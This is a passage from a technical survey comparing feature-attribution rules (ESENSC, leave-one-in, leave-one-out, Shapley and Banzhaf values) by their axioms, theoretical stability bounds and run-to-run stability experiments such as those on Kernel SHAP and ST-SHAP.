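Five axioms single out ESENSC among all possible rules. Two are efficiency and the null-feature property. A third, pairwise interaction splitting, requires that if no interaction involves more than two features, each feature gets its own term plus half of every pair term it belongs to. The fourth, restricted differential marginality, concerns two active features and two value functions. If the difference between the features' marginal contributions is the same under both functions in every context, then the difference between their scores must be the same too. The last, information parsimony, allows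 the scores to depend on at most 2n + 2 values of v. (An earlier version of the paper called the rule ESENSC_rev2 and used a different list of axioms, including an "intermediate inessential-game property".)

Hiraki and colleagues show that none of the five axioms is redundant by giving, for each one, a rule that violates it but satisfies the other four. The layer-1 score violates only the null-feature property, and the plain average of leave-one-in and leave-one-out violates only efficiency. For four or more features, the Shapley value violates only information parsimony. The theorem leaves out the case of three features, where the limit of 2n + 2 subsets equals 8, the total number of subsets. The limit then excludes nothing, so the Shapley value also satisfies all five axioms.

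ESENSC is not linear, and the axioms do not include linearity. Its scores are (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0) for the triple alone and (0, 0, 0, 1) for the D term alone. For the sum of the two functions, linearity would give (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1), but ESENSC gives (0.375, 0.375, 0.375, 0.875). Once D has its own effect, it becomes active, and its score again includes part of the correction for an interaction that does not involve D.

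The repair therefore works only if the effect is exactly zero. If D adds 0.01 to the output in every context, its average effect is 0.01 and its share of the correction is −0.125, so its score is −0.115 even though it always raises the output. Even a tiny nonzero effect makes the score jump from 0 to about −0.125. Hiraki and colleagues give a similar example, in which a feature that never lowers the output gets a score of −0.05.

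ESENSC can also overlook features that matter. Let v be 1 if at least two of A, B and C are present, plus 1 if D is present. A, B and C each score zero under both schemes, so ESENSC treats them as inactive and gives them 0. D is the only active feature and receives the full total of 2, although it adds only 1 in any context. The Shapley values are (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1). The layer-1 scores of (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 1.25) are much closer to these than ESENSC's scores are. Hiraki and colleagues prove that such a false zero can arise only when a feature's interactions with different numbers of other features cancel, as the pairwise and three-way interactions do here.

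Without the D term, no feature is active and ESENSC would have to divide by zero. Hiraki and colleagues exclude such value functions from their theorem, and prove that with four or more features, no rule could satisfy all five axioms if the theorem included these functions. The argument applies to any rule that depends only on v(N), v(∅) and the values of the subsets in layer 1. Suppose that every leave-one-in and leave-one-out score is zero, but v(N) differs from v(∅). For each feature, there is a second value function that agrees with the first on all those values and in which that feature is null. The rule must give the feature the same score under both functions, and the null-feature property makes that score zero. Since this holds for every feature, all the scores are zero and cannot add up to v(N) − v(∅).

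## What mathematical bounds say about stability

Apart from FESP and ESENSC, every rule described so far multiplies each value v(S) by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Lin and colleagues write this as φ = A · v, where v is the list of all 2ⁿ values v(S), φ is the list of n scores, and A is a matrix of weights with one row per feature and one column per subset. With two features, the row for feature 1 is:

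| Rule | v(∅) | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1, 2}) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-in | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Shapley and Banzhaf | −1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 | 1/2 |

A change to the input or the model can affect the scores only by changing v. Stability therefore depends on how much v can change and how much A magnifies that change. Lin and colleagues bound each separately.

### From a change in the input to a change in the scores

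A model is Lipschitz continuous with constant L if its outputs for any two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between those inputs. For the rent model 10 × area + 100 × rooms, L is √(10² + 100²), or about 100.5. A logistic regression passes a weighted sum through an S-shaped curve to get a probability. Its L is a quarter of the length of the coefficient vector, because the curve's steepest slope is 1/4.

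If removed features are replaced with a fixed baseline or marginal draws, each v(S) is Lipschitz with the same constant L as the model. Any two inputs get the same substitutes, so the completed inputs differ only in the features that remain, and averaging over the substitutes keeps the difference in outputs within the model's bound.

Under the conditional rule, a change in the remaining features also changes which substitutes are likely, and the constant rises to L + 2BM. B is the largest absolute value of the output. M is an upper bound on how quickly the distribution of the removed features can shift as the remaining ones change, measured in total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. M is 0 for independent features and grows with dependence. For normally distributed features with variance 1, two of them correlated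 and the rest independent, Lin and colleagues' formula gives an M of 0.58 at a correlation of 0.5, 1.54 at 0.9 and 4.99 at 0.99. If L is 1 and the outputs lie between −1 and 1, a correlation of 0.9 raises the constant from 1 to about 4.1.

The matrix A is simpler to deal with. In any semivalue, the positive weights in a row add up to 1 and the negative ones to −1. If no v(S) moves by more than ε, then no score moves by more than 2ε, and the list of n scores moves a distance of at most 2√n · ε. Combining the two parts gives the bound for input changes:

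‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ 2√n · L · ‖x − x′‖,

with L + 2BM in place of L under the conditional rule. The bound for two models f and f′ that explain the same input has a similar form:

‖φ(f, x) − φ(f′, x)‖ ≤ 2√n · (the largest difference between f and f′).

With a fixed baseline or marginal draws, the bound for model changes depends on the largest difference between the two models over all possible inputs, but under the conditional rule it depends only on inputs that can occur in the data. The conditional rule therefore has the stronger guarantee for model changes, though its guarantee for input changes is weaker.

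These are worst-case limits, and they are often too loose to be useful. For a logistic regression with the coefficients 5, 0, 3 and 1, L is 1.48, so the scores can move by at most 5.9 for each unit of change in the input. But every v(S) is a probability, so each score lies between −1 and 1, and the list of four scores can't move by more than 4. For input changes above 0.68, the bound is therefore larger than the largest possible movement. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are conservative, mainly because one global L has to cover the steepest part of the model. Their bound for the conditional rule is also infinite for perfectly correlated features, although the changes they measured were modest.

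Some models have no finite bound. The lender that rejects every income below 30,000 has a jump in its output, so no L is large enough. The same is true of any decision tree or tree ensemble whose output changes in steps. The bound for model changes still applies to them, because it does not require a finite L.

### What each norm assumes about the disturbance

Leave-one-out, Shapley and Banzhaf values all have the same factor of 2√n, so this bound cannot rank them by stability. It treats each score separately and does not account for the possibility that a disturbance which raises one score as far as possible can change the others only slightly.

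Lin and colleagues also calculate the spectral norm of A, which is the largest change in the scores per unit length of the disturbance. The length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all 2ⁿ values. The first bound instead allows every v(S) to change by up to ε at once, in the worst combination. Methods that use few subsets do worse under the spectral norm, because a disturbance of a given length can fall entirely on those subsets.

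| Rule | Spectral norm | n = 10 | n = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, leave-one-in | √(n + 1) | 3.32 | 5.57 |
| Shapley | √(2/n) | 0.447 | 0.258 |
| Banzhaf | 1/2^(n/2 − 1) | 0.0625 | 0.00006 |

The proof also covers leave-one-in. For a rule that uses only context size k, the spectral norm is √((n + 1) / C(n − 1, k)). The norm is largest at k = 0 (leave-one-in) and k = n − 1 (leave-one-out), where each feature's score is a single marginal contribution rather than an average. With ten features, it drops from 3.32 at those extremes to 1.11 at k = 1 and 0.30 at k = 4. Among all semivalues, the two schemes share the highest norm and the Banzhaf value has the lowest.

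The Shapley value cannot match the Banzhaf value's stability because its scores must add up to v(N) − v(∅), a property called efficiency. If v(N) rises by δ and v(∅) falls by δ, the disturbance has length √2 · δ and the total of the scores must rise by 2δ. The n scores move least when each rises by 2δ/n, which gives a movement of length 2δ/√n. Dividing this by the length of the disturbance gives √(2/n). No efficient linear rule can have a lower spectral norm, and the Shapley value reaches this minimum.

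The spectral norm also gives a sharper version of the first bound. If each of the 2ⁿ values moves by at most ε, the vector of changes has length at most 2^(n/2) · ε. Multiplying by the Banzhaf norm limits the change in the Banzhaf scores to 2ε, without the factor √n. Applying the same argument to one subset size at a time limits the change in the Shapley scores to 2.4ε with ten features and to less than 3.2ε with any number. Leave-one-out scores can still move by 2√n · ε, or 6.3ε with ten features. This happens when v(N) rises by ε and every v(N without i) falls by ε, which raises all n scores by 2ε. These sharper limits follow from the definitions and do not appear in Lin and colleagues' theorems. They show that the methods share a factor in the first bound because of the proof technique, and that they are not equally stable.

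### Noise that moves every score together

Much of the high norm of both schemes comes from disturbances that don't change the rankings. Every leave-one-out score contains v(N), so an error in v(N) shifts them all by the same amount. In the worst disturbance for ten features, v(N) accounts for 91% of the squared length. An error in v(∅) likewise shifts all leave-one-in scores by the same amount.

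Equal surplus starts from leave-one-in scores, and ENSC starts from leave-one-out scores. Each then corrects every feature equally, which removes most of this shared error. A direct calculation from the definitions gives a norm of 1 after the correction, down from √(n + 1). The layer-1 score, which averages equal surplus and ENSC, has a norm of 1/√2, or about 0.71, when there are four or more features.

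Independent noise is a less extreme assumption than worst-case error. If each v(S) has an independent random error with variance s², the variance of a score is s² times the sum of the squared weights in its row of A. Rankings depend on differences between scores, so the last column of the table gives the variance of the difference between two scores.

| Rule (n = 10) | Spectral norm | Variance of one score | Variance of the difference between two scores |
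|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-in, leave-one-out | 3.32 | 2s² | 2s² |
| Equal surplus, ENSC | 1 | 0.92s² | 2s² |
| Layer-1 | 0.71 | 0.47s² | s² |
| Shapley | 0.45 | 0.046s² | 0.059s² |
| Banzhaf | 0.06 | 0.004s² | 0.008s² |

The equal corrections make individual scores less noisy but do not change the ranking, because adding the same number to every score leaves the differences between scores the same. The layer-1 score halves the variance of the differences because it averages two measurements of each feature.

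The comparison favours Shapley and Banzhaf values in one respect, because computing them exactly takes 1,024 values of v, while either scheme takes 11. If the noise is fresh each time, a user who can make 1,024 evaluations could compute each of the 11 values 93 times and average the results. The variance of a leave-one-out score would then be about 0.02s², less than half that of the Shapley value but still above that of the Banzhaf value. Repetition does not help if the error is the same every time, as when someone replaces the model with a slightly different one.

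With a deterministic model and a fixed baseline, s² is zero, so noise does not affect the scores. Sampling under the marginal rule adds noise, and the amount depends on S. The value v(N) has no noise, because no features need filling in. A single draw for v(N without i) fills in only feature i, while a single draw for v({i}) fills in all the others. If the model is a sum of ten independent features with equal influence, the draw for v({i}) has nine times the variance. The user can avoid most of this extra noise by filling in v({i}) and v(∅) from the same rows of data, because the other nine features then contribute the same amount to both and cancel out.

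Lin and colleagues also bound the number of draws needed to estimate one v(S). For outputs between −1 and 1, about 2,950 draws are enough to come within 0.05 with 95% probability. If the output is itself a probability, its range is half as wide, and about 740 draws are enough by the same inequality.

### When a disturbance changes the ranking

A low norm can also mean that the scores are small. The Banzhaf value gives each member of a ten-feature interaction 1/512 of the interaction's magnitude, so a tiny error could reorder the features. Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, warn that semivalues differ in scale and that the same absolute change may mean different things for different rules. They therefore study how large a disturbance must be to reverse the order of two scores.

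Wang and Jia study data valuation, where the players are training examples instead of features and v(S) is the performance of a model trained on the examples in S. They compare players i and j by adding each to the same set of others. A pair counts as distinguishable if, for every size of that set, adding i gives a higher v than adding j by at least τ on average. The "safety margin" of a rule is the length of the shortest disturbance to v that can reverse the rule's ordering of such a pair. By their formulas, with ten players, the margin of the Shapley value is 5.8 times that of leave-one-out, and the margin of the Banzhaf value is 16 times that of leave-one-out. Leave-one-in has the same margin as leave-one-out. Wang and Jia prove that the Banzhaf value has the largest margin of all semivalues. It weights all subsets equally, so an adversary cannot do more damage by targeting the subsets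 with the most weight.

The definition excludes the pairs for which the choice of rule matters most. In the earlier example, where A and B duplicate each other and C and D work only together, A contributes 2 more than C when no other feature is present but 3 less when B and D are present. The pair is therefore not distinguishable for any positive τ, and the theorem does not apply to it. Wang and Jia compare how well different rules preserve an order that is the same at every context size.

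In their experiments, the advantage was much larger than one might expect from a factor of 16. They valued training images from CIFAR-10 five times, with a different random training seed each time. The average rank correlation between runs was 0.001 for leave-one-out, 0.038 for Shapley and 0.856 for Banzhaf. Computing v by training a neural network on each subset is very noisy, whereas explaining the prediction of one finished model involves no training noise.

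The Banzhaf value's advantage also depends on the kind of disturbance. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (2025) changes the performance measure used for v instead of adding noise. The Banzhaf ranking was comparatively stable under one family of changes and about as unstable as the Shapley ranking under two others. *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (2025) traces such differences to context size. On the Titanic dataset, different performance measures agreed most closely at the middle sizes, which the Banzhaf value weights most heavily, and the Banzhaf ranking was clearly the most stable. On datasets where agreement was similar at every size, the Banzhaf ranking was no more stable than the Shapley ranking.

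### Leave-one-in and leave-one-out under input changes

The two schemes have the same spectral norm, but a change in the input cannot disturb v in every possible way. In particular, it cannot change v(∅), which contains none of the input's values, and it can change v({i}) only through feature i. With a fixed baseline or marginal draws, the leave-one-in score of feature i therefore moves by at most L times the change in that feature alone. Squaring these limits and adding them up over all features gives

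‖leave-one-in(x) − leave-one-in(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖.

The limit for leave-one-in has no factor of √n, and with 30 features it is 11 times lower than the general limit. Under the conditional rule, by the same argument, the limit is L + 2BM. The sharper limits for Banzhaf and Shapley values from the previous calculation become 2L and 3.2L, so leave-one-in has the strongest guarantee of the four methods for input changes.

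Leave-one-out has no equivalent, because v(N) depends on every feature and appears in every score. A simple model shows how far its scores can move. The model's output is max(0, the sum of the n features − (n − 1)), the baseline is 0, and every feature in the input is 1. With ten features, the output is 1, deleting any feature reduces it to 0, and L is √10, or 3.16. Lowering every feature from 1 to 0.95 reduces the sum from 10 to 9.5 and the output from 1 to 0.5.

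| Rule | Score of each feature at 1 | Score of each feature at 0.95 | Movement of the scores ÷ movement of the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-in | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Shapley | 0.1 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Banzhaf | 0.0020 | 0.0010 | 0.02 |

The leave-one-out ratio of 10 is √10 times L, so a factor of √n is unavoidable. That ratio is half the general limit, and other models come closer. If the output slopes up around the original input and down around each input with one feature deleted, both parts of the score move in the same direction, and the ratio can reach 97% of the limit with ten features.

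Leave-one-in is perfectly stable here but uninformative, because it scores every feature at zero both before and after the change, even though the output halves. The other three rules' scores halve with the output, so they are equally sensitive in relative terms. The Shapley ratio is a tenth of the leave-one-out ratio only because the Shapley scores are a tenth as large.

Each leave-one-in score depends only on the value of its own feature, which explains both the method's good stability guarantee and how little information its scores give. Changes to other features cannot affect the score, even when they change how much the feature matters. With marginal draws, the score is the value of the feature's partial dependence curve (the average output of the model as one feature varies) minus the overall average output. Two loan applicants with the same income therefore get the same leave-one-in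 score for income, even if income decides one application and is irrelevant to the other.

### Guarantees for most pairs of inputs

One steep spot in a model makes L large, even if real inputs never come near it. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2022) therefore requires the Lipschitz condition only for a share 1 − α of nearby pairs drawn from the data. It measures a method's stability by its "astuteness", the probability that two inputs at most a distance r apart get scores that differ by no more than λ times the distance between the inputs.

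They replace removed features with zeros. For leave-one-out, they state that astuteness is at least 1 − α when λ is 2√n · L. For SHAP, λ is the same, but the probability may be lower because zero-filled inputs may break the Lipschitz condition more often than real inputs do. Their third result concerns RISE, which scores a feature by the average output over random subsets that include it. Its λ is only √n · L, but the proof requires the model to meet the Lipschitz condition everywhere.

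Khan and colleagues' leave-one-out guarantee can fail unless the model is also smooth on inputs with one feature set to zero, although they say it needs no extra assumption about such inputs. Suppose the model is 100 · (x₁ − x₂) and the two columns are always equal in the data. The output is 0 for every real input, so the model meets the condition for any positive L. Yet the leave-one-out scores are 100 · x₂ and −100 · x₁, which change by 100 for each unit of change in the columns. The proof assumes that v(N) changes at least as much as v(N without i), but here v(N) stays at 0 while v(N without i) changes. Lin and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming a Lipschitz constant for all possible inputs.

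Khan and colleagues compared the guarantees with measurements on seven datasets and four types of model, averaging astuteness over a range of λ to get a score between 0 and 1. CXPlain, which represented leave-one-out methods, exceeded its guaranteed score by between 0.003 and 0.73. RISE has the lowest guaranteed λ but was less astute than SHAP in all 27 combinations of dataset and model with reported scores, so an upper limit on instability is a poor basis for choosing between methods. They also defined "nearby" generously, setting r to the median distance between training points, so that about half of all pairs counted as neighbours.

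Both this theory and that of Lin and colleagues imply that a smoother model gets more stable explanations. Khan and colleagues confirmed this by limiting the Lipschitz constant of a neural network during training. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the strictest limit reduced accuracy on test images from 97.6% to 80.9%, while a mild limit reduced it only to 96.9%.

### Changes to the model

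Leave-one-in can lose its advantage when the model changes instead of the input. Lin and colleagues show that the effect on v(S) depends on where the fill-in rule makes the models run. Choose any region of inputs, such as the realistic ones, and let Q be the probability that the completed input falls inside it. The two models' values of v(S) then differ by at most

Q · (the largest difference inside the region) + (1 − Q) · 2B.

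If two models with outputs between −1 and 1 differ by at most 0.01 on realistic inputs, their values of v(S) also differ by at most 0.01 when every completed input is realistic. If only half of the completed inputs are realistic, the bound rises to 1.005, which is too high to be useful.

Leave-one-out compares the original input, which is realistic, with the same input after one feature is replaced. With a fixed baseline, leave-one-in runs the model on an input in which all features but one are at the baseline, such as a single patch of a photograph on a grey background. Two classifiers trained on photographs may agree closely on photographs, but there is little reason to expect them to agree on such an image. If two models agree on every input with at most one feature at its baseline, their leave-one-out scores are identical, but their leave-one-in scores can still be completely different.

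Leave-one-in does not necessarily have this disadvantage with marginal draws. If all the substitutes come from the same row of data, v({i}) uses a real row with only feature i replaced, while leave-one-out uses the input with feature i taken from a random row. Averaged over inputs from the data, both schemes run the model on the same mixture of realistic and unrealistic combinations. In the example of the flats, each scheme pairs the wrong number of rooms with an area half the time. But if a program draws each feature from a different row, leave-one-in combines values from many unrelated rows and is again more exposed to unrealistic combinations.

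*Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations* (Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues, 2021) uses a looser measure of similarity between models, the average squared difference between their predictions over the data. Conditional scores remain stable by this measure. For either scheme, the root-mean-square change in a feature's score is at most the root-mean-square difference between the models' predictions, because conditional averaging cannot increase a mean square.

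Marginal scores can be unstable however similar the models' predictions are. The two rent models from the earlier example make identical predictions on the data, but their marginal scores for rooms differ by 150, so no constant multiple of the difference in predictions can bound the difference in scores. Miroshnikov and colleagues point out that this matters when a company retrains a model periodically, because the explanations may change even though the predictions do not.

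Their remedy is to combine dependent features into groups and treat each group as one feature. If the groups are independent, the marginal and conditional rules give the same v for every set of groups, so marginal scores become as stable as conditional ones. In the flats example, area and rooms would form a single group with the same score under both rent models. The score would no longer show how much of the rent each model attributes to the rooms, which is the only difference between the models.

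## Experiments that compute the same explanation many times

Experiments on run-to-run stability have focused on sampling-based methods, especially Kernel SHAP. They also matter for leave-one-in and leave-one-out, because one proposed remedy for Kernel SHAP's instability relies on the subsets these schemes use, and because both schemes' scores can vary between runs when the fill-in values are sampled.

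### How Kernel SHAP chooses its subsets

Kernel SHAP's budget is the number of feature subsets it may evaluate besides the empty and full sets. According to the SHAP library's documentation, the default is 2n + 2,048, where n is the number of features. With up to 11 features, that is enough for every subset, so none have to be chosen at random. With 12 features, it covers about half of the subsets.

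The library starts with the smallest and largest subsets and works inwards, one layer at a time. As Olsen and Jullum (2024) describe in *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP*, it evaluates every subset in a layer if random draws with the remaining budget would be expected to include each one at least once. Otherwise it spends the rest of the budget on random draws from all the remaining layers.

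*Shaping Up SHAP* gives an example with 15 features and a budget of 1,200, and compares Kernel SHAP with its own alternative, ST-SHAP ("Stable SHAP").

| Layer | Subsets in the layer | Evaluated by Kernel SHAP | Evaluated by ST-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 210 | 210 | 210 |
| 3 | 910 | part of a random 960 from layers 3 to 7 | 910 |
| 4 | 2,730 | part of the same 960 | 50 at random |
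| 5 to 7 | 28,886 | part of the same 960 | 0 |

After two layers, Kernel SHAP has 960 evaluations left, enough to cover all of layer 3. But it enumerates a layer only if random draws would hit each of its subsets at least once on average. Layer 3 has only 26% of the remaining kernel weight, so 960 draws would hit each of its subsets 0.27 times on average. Kernel SHAP therefore samples from all 32,526 subsets in layers 3 to 7, and the next run selects different ones. It would enumerate layer 3 only with a budget of about 3,740 evaluations, well above the default of 2,078 for 15 features.

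The regression weights of the sampled subsets are random too. Olsen and Jullum point out that each weight is proportional to the number of times Kernel SHAP drew that subset, so two runs could select the same subsets and still produce different scores. They replace the count with its expected value for a subset drawn at least once. They also found that version 0.46.0 of the library pairs each sampled subset with its complement (the features it leaves out), except in the middle layer when n is even, and could not tell whether this was deliberate. With both changes, Kernel SHAP needed 5% to 50% fewer subsets to reach the same accuracy.

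### Filling one layer at a time

ST-SHAP evaluates layers in full until the remaining budget can't cover the next one, and samples only in that layer. In the example, it evaluates all of layer 3 and has 50 evaluations left for layer 4. If the budget ends exactly at the end of a layer, which for 15 features means 30, 240 or 1,150 subsets, the computation involves no random sampling. A budget of 30 gives the layer-1 score.

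The experiments in *Shaping Up SHAP* cover eight datasets with 12 to 57 features and four types of model: support vector machines, random forests, logistic regression and multilayer perceptrons (a basic kind of neural network). For each dataset, the researchers picked ten test inputs at random and explained each one 20 times. They limited every explanation to four features with nonzero scores and measured the Jaccard overlap of these feature sets.

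For one input from the Dry Bean dataset, which has 16 features, Kernel SHAP with a budget of 200 had an overlap of 0.74. This value does not fit the paper's definition of overlap, which is the number of features found in all 20 explanations divided by the number found in at least one. If even one explanation differs from the others, at most three features are common to all and at least five appear somewhere, so the overlap cannot be between 0.6 and 1. The 0.74 is presumably an average over pairs of explanations. If so, and if no pair differed by more than one feature, 65% of the pairs did not match.

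ST-SHAP had an overlap of 1.0 whenever its layers were complete. On the Boston housing data, which has 13 features, layers were complete at budgets of 26, 182 and 754. Between complete layers, ST-SHAP was generally more stable than Kernel SHAP on Dry Bean, but on Boston this was mainly true when the budget was close to completing a layer. With many features, completing layers soon requires a large number of subsets. For the Spambase dataset, which has 57 features, finishing layer 3 takes 61,826 subsets.

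An overlap of 1.0 shows that the calculation is deterministic, which already follows from using the same subsets and fill-in values each time. Leave-one-in alone and leave-one-out alone would also reach 1.0 with a fixed fill-in if the program always broke ties the same way, so the result is not evidence that combining the two schemes makes them more stable. Kernel SHAP would also reach 1.0 if a fixed random seed made it draw the same subsets every time, although its scores would still depend on the seed. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that the seed for drawing subsets has no effect when Kernel SHAP samples them, so users cannot rely on setting it.

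Olsen and Jullum tried a similar rule, which adds a whole layer as soon as the budget allows. It gave accurate Shapley values when every layer was complete, but was so erratic in between that they call it unreliable. The kernel weights may explain why. In the SHAP library, the sampled subsets are given the total weight of all the unfinished layers. If ST-SHAP does the same, its 50 random subsets in the 15-feature example have 36% of the total weight, and each counts about 14 times as much as a subset sampled by Kernel SHAP. This finding does not contradict the Dry Bean result, because Olsen and Jullum measured the distance from exact Shapley values, while the Dry Bean result concerns agreement between runs.

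*Shaping Up SHAP* also tests fidelity, which is how well the fitted additive model reproduces the original model's outputs. ST-SHAP did about as well as Kernel SHAP on most datasets and generally better on Spambase, and fidelity was often high with layer 1 alone. However, the test uses the same subsets that were used to fit the additive model. On Dry Bean, fidelity tended to fall as the budget grew, because the additive model had to match the outputs for a wider variety of subsets.

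The same scores can look faithful or unfaithful depending on the subsets used to test them. Suppose the output is 1 when at least two of ten features are present and 0 otherwise. Every feature then has a layer-1 score of 0.1, which is also its exact Shapley value. The additive model predicts 0.1 for a subset of one feature, where the true output is 0, and 0.9 for a subset of nine, where the true output is 1. Its R² on layer 1, the share of the variation in the outputs that it reproduces, is therefore 0.96. But for every subset of five features, it predicts 0.5 when the true output is 1.

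### Redrawing the fill-in values

Completing a layer removes only the randomness in the choice of subsets. Under the marginal rule, redrawing the rows of background data can change ST-SHAP's scores between runs even when its layers are complete.

Hwang and colleagues drew five sets of 100 background rows for the same model and input. Three of their four datasets have only eight or ten features, few enough for their budget to cover every subset, so any disagreement between Kernel SHAP runs on those datasets must come from the background rows. The fourth, German Credit, has 16 features, so subset sampling adds to the variation. For one refused loan in that dataset, two runs had no top-three feature in common. The top three were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan length in one run, and savings, checking account status and credit history in the other.

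Such disagreement occurred even when the model was confident in its prediction. The distance between two lists of scores often understated the disagreement, because a small change in the scores can change which feature ranks first. Hwang and colleagues also tried summarising the background data by cluster centres. This reduced the variation between runs, but the scores could differ sharply from those computed with the full training data. Using cluster centres changes v itself, and therefore the Shapley values being estimated.

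Using more background rows reduces the noise without this side effect. In *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) used a SHAP method designed for neural networks to explain a network that predicts deaths in intensive care. They redrew the background 100 times at each of several sizes. Between 100 and 1,000 rows, the variance of the scores' magnitudes, summed over 21 features such as age and heart rate, fell about 13-fold. Averaging over ten times as many independent rows should reduce it about tenfold. Even with 1,000 rows, the exact order of the features changed between draws, though the most and least important features moved less than those in the middle.

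Neither experiment includes leave-one-in or leave-one-out, but we can calculate the noise in their scores for a simple case. Suppose the output is the sum of ten independent features, each with variance 1, and each v(S) with missing features is an average over 100 background rows. Each missing feature then adds 1/100 to the variance of v(S).

If the program draws separate rows for each v(S), v({i}) has nine missing features and a variance of 0.09, while v(∅) has ten and a variance of 0.10. The leave-one-in score is the difference between these two values, so its variance is the sum of theirs, 0.19. For leave-one-out, v(N) has no noise and v(N without i) has one missing feature, so the score's variance is 0.01.

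If all values of v use the same background rows, the noise from the other nine features cancels. Both schemes then give exactly the same score, which is the feature's value minus its average in those rows. The variance of this score is 0.01.

| Scheme | Background rows | Variance of one score | Variance of the difference between two scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-in | separate for each v(S) | 0.19 | 0.18 |
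| Leave-one-out | separate for each v(S) | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Leave-one-in | shared | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Leave-one-out | shared | 0.01 | 0.02 |

If each value were computed from separate rows, leave-one-in would need 1,900 rows per value to match the variance of leave-one-out with 100. Kernel SHAP uses one background dataset for all subsets, and computing leave-one-in scores the same way avoids the need for these extra rows.

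The cancellation is complete only because the model is a sum. Suppose instead that the output is the product of two independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, and both equal 1 in the input. With 100 shared rows, the leave-one-out score still has a variance of 0.01, but the leave-one-in score has a variance of 0.02. The second feature's background values multiply the effect of the first, so they no longer cancel.

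### Sampling until the top features separate

Users often care more about which features rank highest than about the exact scores. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, therefore keep sampling until statistical tests confirm the top K features with an error probability of at most α. The user can ask for just the correct set of K features or for their correct order as well.

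Testing repeatedly and stopping at the first significant result would produce too many false confirmations. Goldwasser and Hooker offer two ways round this. SPRT-SHAP adds samples to Kernel SHAP and applies a sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s and which remains valid however often it is repeated. StableSHAP estimates each feature's Shapley value from its own random subsets. When it cannot separate two features, it discards their samples and draws new ones, using this estimate of how many each feature needs:

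samples = (z / gap)² · (σᵢ² + σⱼ²)

Here, gap is the difference between the two estimated scores, σᵢ² and σⱼ² are the variances of a single sample for each feature, and z is 1.645 when α is 0.1. If the scores are 0.30 and 0.25 and each σ is 0.2, the formula gives 87 samples per feature. If the second score is 0.29 instead, the number rises to 2,165, because a gap one fifth as large requires 25 times as many samples.

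The tests covered neural networks trained on five datasets, with 30 inputs per setting and 50 runs per input. A run counted as an error if it confirmed a top K different from the most common one. StableSHAP's highest error rate on any input was 10% when α was 0.1 and 20% when α was 0.2, so it stayed within its limits. Ordinary Shapley sampling with the same total number of samples made more errors on the Adult income data, often exceeding α. SPRT-SHAP's error rate never exceeded 8%, but in nine of ten settings it confirmed the order of the top five features too rarely for an error rate to be reported. These figures include only inputs on which the method confirmed a result in at least 90% of runs, so they describe the easier cases.

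Goldwasser and Hooker also applied their tests to ordinary SHAP estimates made with the default budget. On German Credit, with α at 0.05, they could not confirm even the top feature for more than a quarter of the inputs.

They test only Shapley estimates and LIME, not a one-feature scheme, though they name LOCO, which retrains the model without a feature, as a method that fits their framework. A leave-one-out score with marginal draws is also an average of random samples, so their approach should work for it too. Ties would be a problem, because in the earlier example where A and B duplicate each other, both leave-one-out scores are exactly zero and no number of samples can separate them. With a fixed baseline, the scores would not vary from random sampling, so there would be nothing to test.

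### Measuring separation between the scores

Conti, Parafita and Brando (*Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, 2026) run a method many times on the same input and estimate the distribution of each feature's scores. The distance between two features is 1 minus the fraction of the total area covered by their distribution curves that the two curves share. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. A method is k-stable for an input if k is the largest number of top-ranked features that are all at least a chosen distance apart, normally 0.9. For two bell curves of equal width, a distance of 0.9 means their averages are about 2.7 standard deviations apart.

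They compared LIME, SHAP, a random baseline and DiCE, a method that looks for small changes to the input that would alter the prediction. They used four datasets, with 50 inputs from each and 50 runs per input. For a random forest, the table gives the share of inputs on which the first method's k was at least as high as the second's. Opposite comparisons can add up to more than 100% because ties count in both directions.

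| Comparison | Churn | Diabetes | Heart Disease | Mobile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP against LIME | 100% | 100% | 74% | 96% |
| LIME against SHAP | 0% | 0% | 36% | 16% |
| LIME against DiCE | 98% | 96% | 88% | 100% |
| Random against DiCE | 96% | 34% | 64% | 82% |

We can learn little about Shapley values themselves from SHAP's perfect results on Churn and Diabetes. Conti and colleagues explain that the number of samples was so large that SHAP's scores hardly varied. DiCE often did no better than random scores. For LIME, Conti and colleagues also checked whether the top features separate as a group from all the others. On Churn, the top six did so for about 60% of inputs and the top four for only about 30%. A top-four overlap can therefore be low because the cut-off falls between features with similar scores.

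Conti and colleagues do not test leave-one-in or leave-one-out either. With a fixed baseline, either scheme would be perfectly separable by their measure if it gave every feature a different score. But in the four-feature example, leave-one-in gives A and B the same score of 2, so k would be only 1 even though the scores never change. Conti and colleagues also acknowledge that perfect separability does not make scores correct.

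The measure is also computed from each feature's distribution separately, so it includes noise that shifts all the scores together. Noise in v(∅) alone never changes the leave-one-in ranking, but it can make the distributions overlap, and the ranking would then appear unreliable by this measure.

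## Experiments that change the input, the model or the data

### Searching for the worst nearby input

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) ran an early test of input stability in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*. They proposed the local Lipschitz ratio and searched around each input for the neighbour that made it largest, changing no feature by more than 0.1. The search could compute up to 200 explanations per input, or 40 for LIME and SHAP, which take longer.

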